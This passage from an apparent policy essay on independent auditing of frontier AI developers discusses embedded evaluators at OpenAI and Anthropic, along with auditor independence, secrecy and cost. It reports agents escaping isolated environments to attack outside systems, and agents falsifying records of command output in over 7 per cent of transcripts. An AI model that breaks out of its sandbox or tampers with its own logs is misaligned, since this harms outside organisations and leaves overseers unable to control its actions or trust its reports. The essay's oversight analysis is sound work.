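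Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, investigated with two members of METR's staff. Their full report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), has the same title as his summary. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and arranged conversations with staff. Outsiders testing OpenAI's public products could not have learned most of this, because GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity and an internal model for most of the rest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the conclusion seems right in this case.

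The investigation was still much narrower than an audit. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on its premises and later extended this to six. The agreed scope was the agents' behaviour, and nearly all the data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not assess the safeguards, the full extent of the breach or OpenAI's plans to prevent another, and they could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had shut down. Their report provides strong evidence that the isolation failed, but almost none on whether OpenAI has fixed it.

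It also found that agents had deliberately falsified the record of what a command had produced in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in altering the underlying source of the transcripts. But auditors of AI systems, unlike auditors of helmets and cladding, have to consider that the model may have tampered with the evidence, even if the company is honest. That is a good reason to develop tamper-evident logs before the rest of AAL-4.

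Six days was too short for three people to read 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. That involvement could have biased its analyses, so another developer's model might have been a better choice if the investigators could have used one securely.

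Anthropic's incidents began with misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Claude models reached the open internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, and the Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest breach, although Anthropic may have found out sooner. METR is investigating these incidents too.

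Neither case shows how often isolation fails. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants developers to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The figure is an allegation, and a company that records its incidents carefully can be sued over more of them. A regulator who wants complete logs should probably punish concealment much more heavily than the incidents themselves.

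### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, after these incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By the end of November both companies had signed agreements, but on very different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
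|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff |
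| What the developer can keep out of the published report | Narrow categories of information, which METR can publicly dispute | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive its access. This seems close to what Amodei promised, at least for one team. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The middle tier will be able to publish without approval, but the lowest tier cannot.

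On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks), and the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's promise.

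Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

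The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of Transluce's terms, because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found something similar, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce will at least publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

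Apollo's rule about staff conversations is easier to defend because it protects OpenAI from rumours. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But an employee who knows of an undocumented problem may be unable to get it into the report, and the most the public would learn is that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

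It is too early to say whether any of this has made models safer. Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027, and Apollo's may run until March. As of 28 November, accounts of OpenAI's programme described its terms but not its findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

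Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. Screening people for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a critic.

Some evaluators take payment from the developers they assess, and others do not. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which will supply devices, workspace and computing. METR and Redwood took no payment for the July investigation, though METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argued that embedded evaluators should not have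 other significant business with the developers they assess.

Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an assessor that depends on a developer for access, because the developer can still respond to a harsh report by refusing access for the next assessment. Transluce faces this pressure because it hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when plants could no longer choose and pay them, but nobody has tried this with AI developers. Publishing every refusal of access is a partial substitute, because it makes retaliation more visible.

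According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss an examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI joined these programmes voluntarily and could decline to renew them.

Employees may also fear for their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, assessors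 will learn less from interviews, even with staff on the approved list. A written rule about what employees may tell assessors would protect both the staff and the company's secrets better than making employees guess.

### Secrets and costs

Developers' main objection to deep access is that evaluators might pass trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced terms that gave METR the right to publish without a veto.

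Companies have reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, and an auditor with broad access would be another target for thieves. They propose remedies that other industries use, such as having auditors work on company premises and devices. Another is the small "clean team", which companies considering a merger let read documents that nobody else on the other side may see. METR follows a similar practice at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Secure computing systems could also let an auditor test a model without copying it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small AI systems that were not in commercial use.

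Some measures to protect a developer's secrets would make the audit worse. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues instead want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it does not learn to prepare for the tests. Employees are also less likely to speak frankly in an interview if a company minder is present.

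Information that developers keep secret can also matter for safety. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR because METR's staff may also work for other companies, but experts have worried about Astra's looped architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such information after an internal review when the risk justifies it, which leaves the developer to decide when an auditor needs it.

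Redactions are easier to manage, because an auditor can say whether they matter without revealing the redacted material. The July report began with a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. A law could require a statement like this in every audit report with almost no burden on the developer.

The objection about cost looks weaker, at least for large companies. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the American state laws, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue and a $5 million audit 1 per cent. The estimates may be too low, since the July investigation used $400,000 of computing in six days. They may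 also leave out some of the time the developer's engineers spend answering questions. These costs would be a much heavier burden for a young company with little revenue, which is an argument for applying the deeper audits only to the most advanced developers.

### A shortage of auditors

Few organisations can do this work. METR is assessing Anthropic's risks, investigating its incidents and planning two assessments at OpenAI. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing a ban on embedding the same evaluators in two companies at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but make the shortage worse. If six developers each needed a separate team of six for a year, they would need 36 specialists. AAL-3 also calls for more than one audit firm per developer.

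Money may help build capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. A large consulting firm can hire quickly, but few people understand how evaluations of frontier models go wrong, and the developers want to hire them too. Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor could bring in specialists, such as biologists or security engineers, for the parts it cannot do itself. They also warn that rapid growth could turn auditing into a box-ticking exercise.

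Someone therefore has to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Because some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would presumably seek accreditation, someone else should have the final say on the standards.

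Such a body could repeat a sample of each auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or test auditors on models with planted flaws. Either would require its own access to developers' secrets, and developers would presumably object again. Without such checks, readers have to rely on what auditors disclose about themselves. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An accurate description will help readers spot a weak audit, but it is still a form of self-certification.
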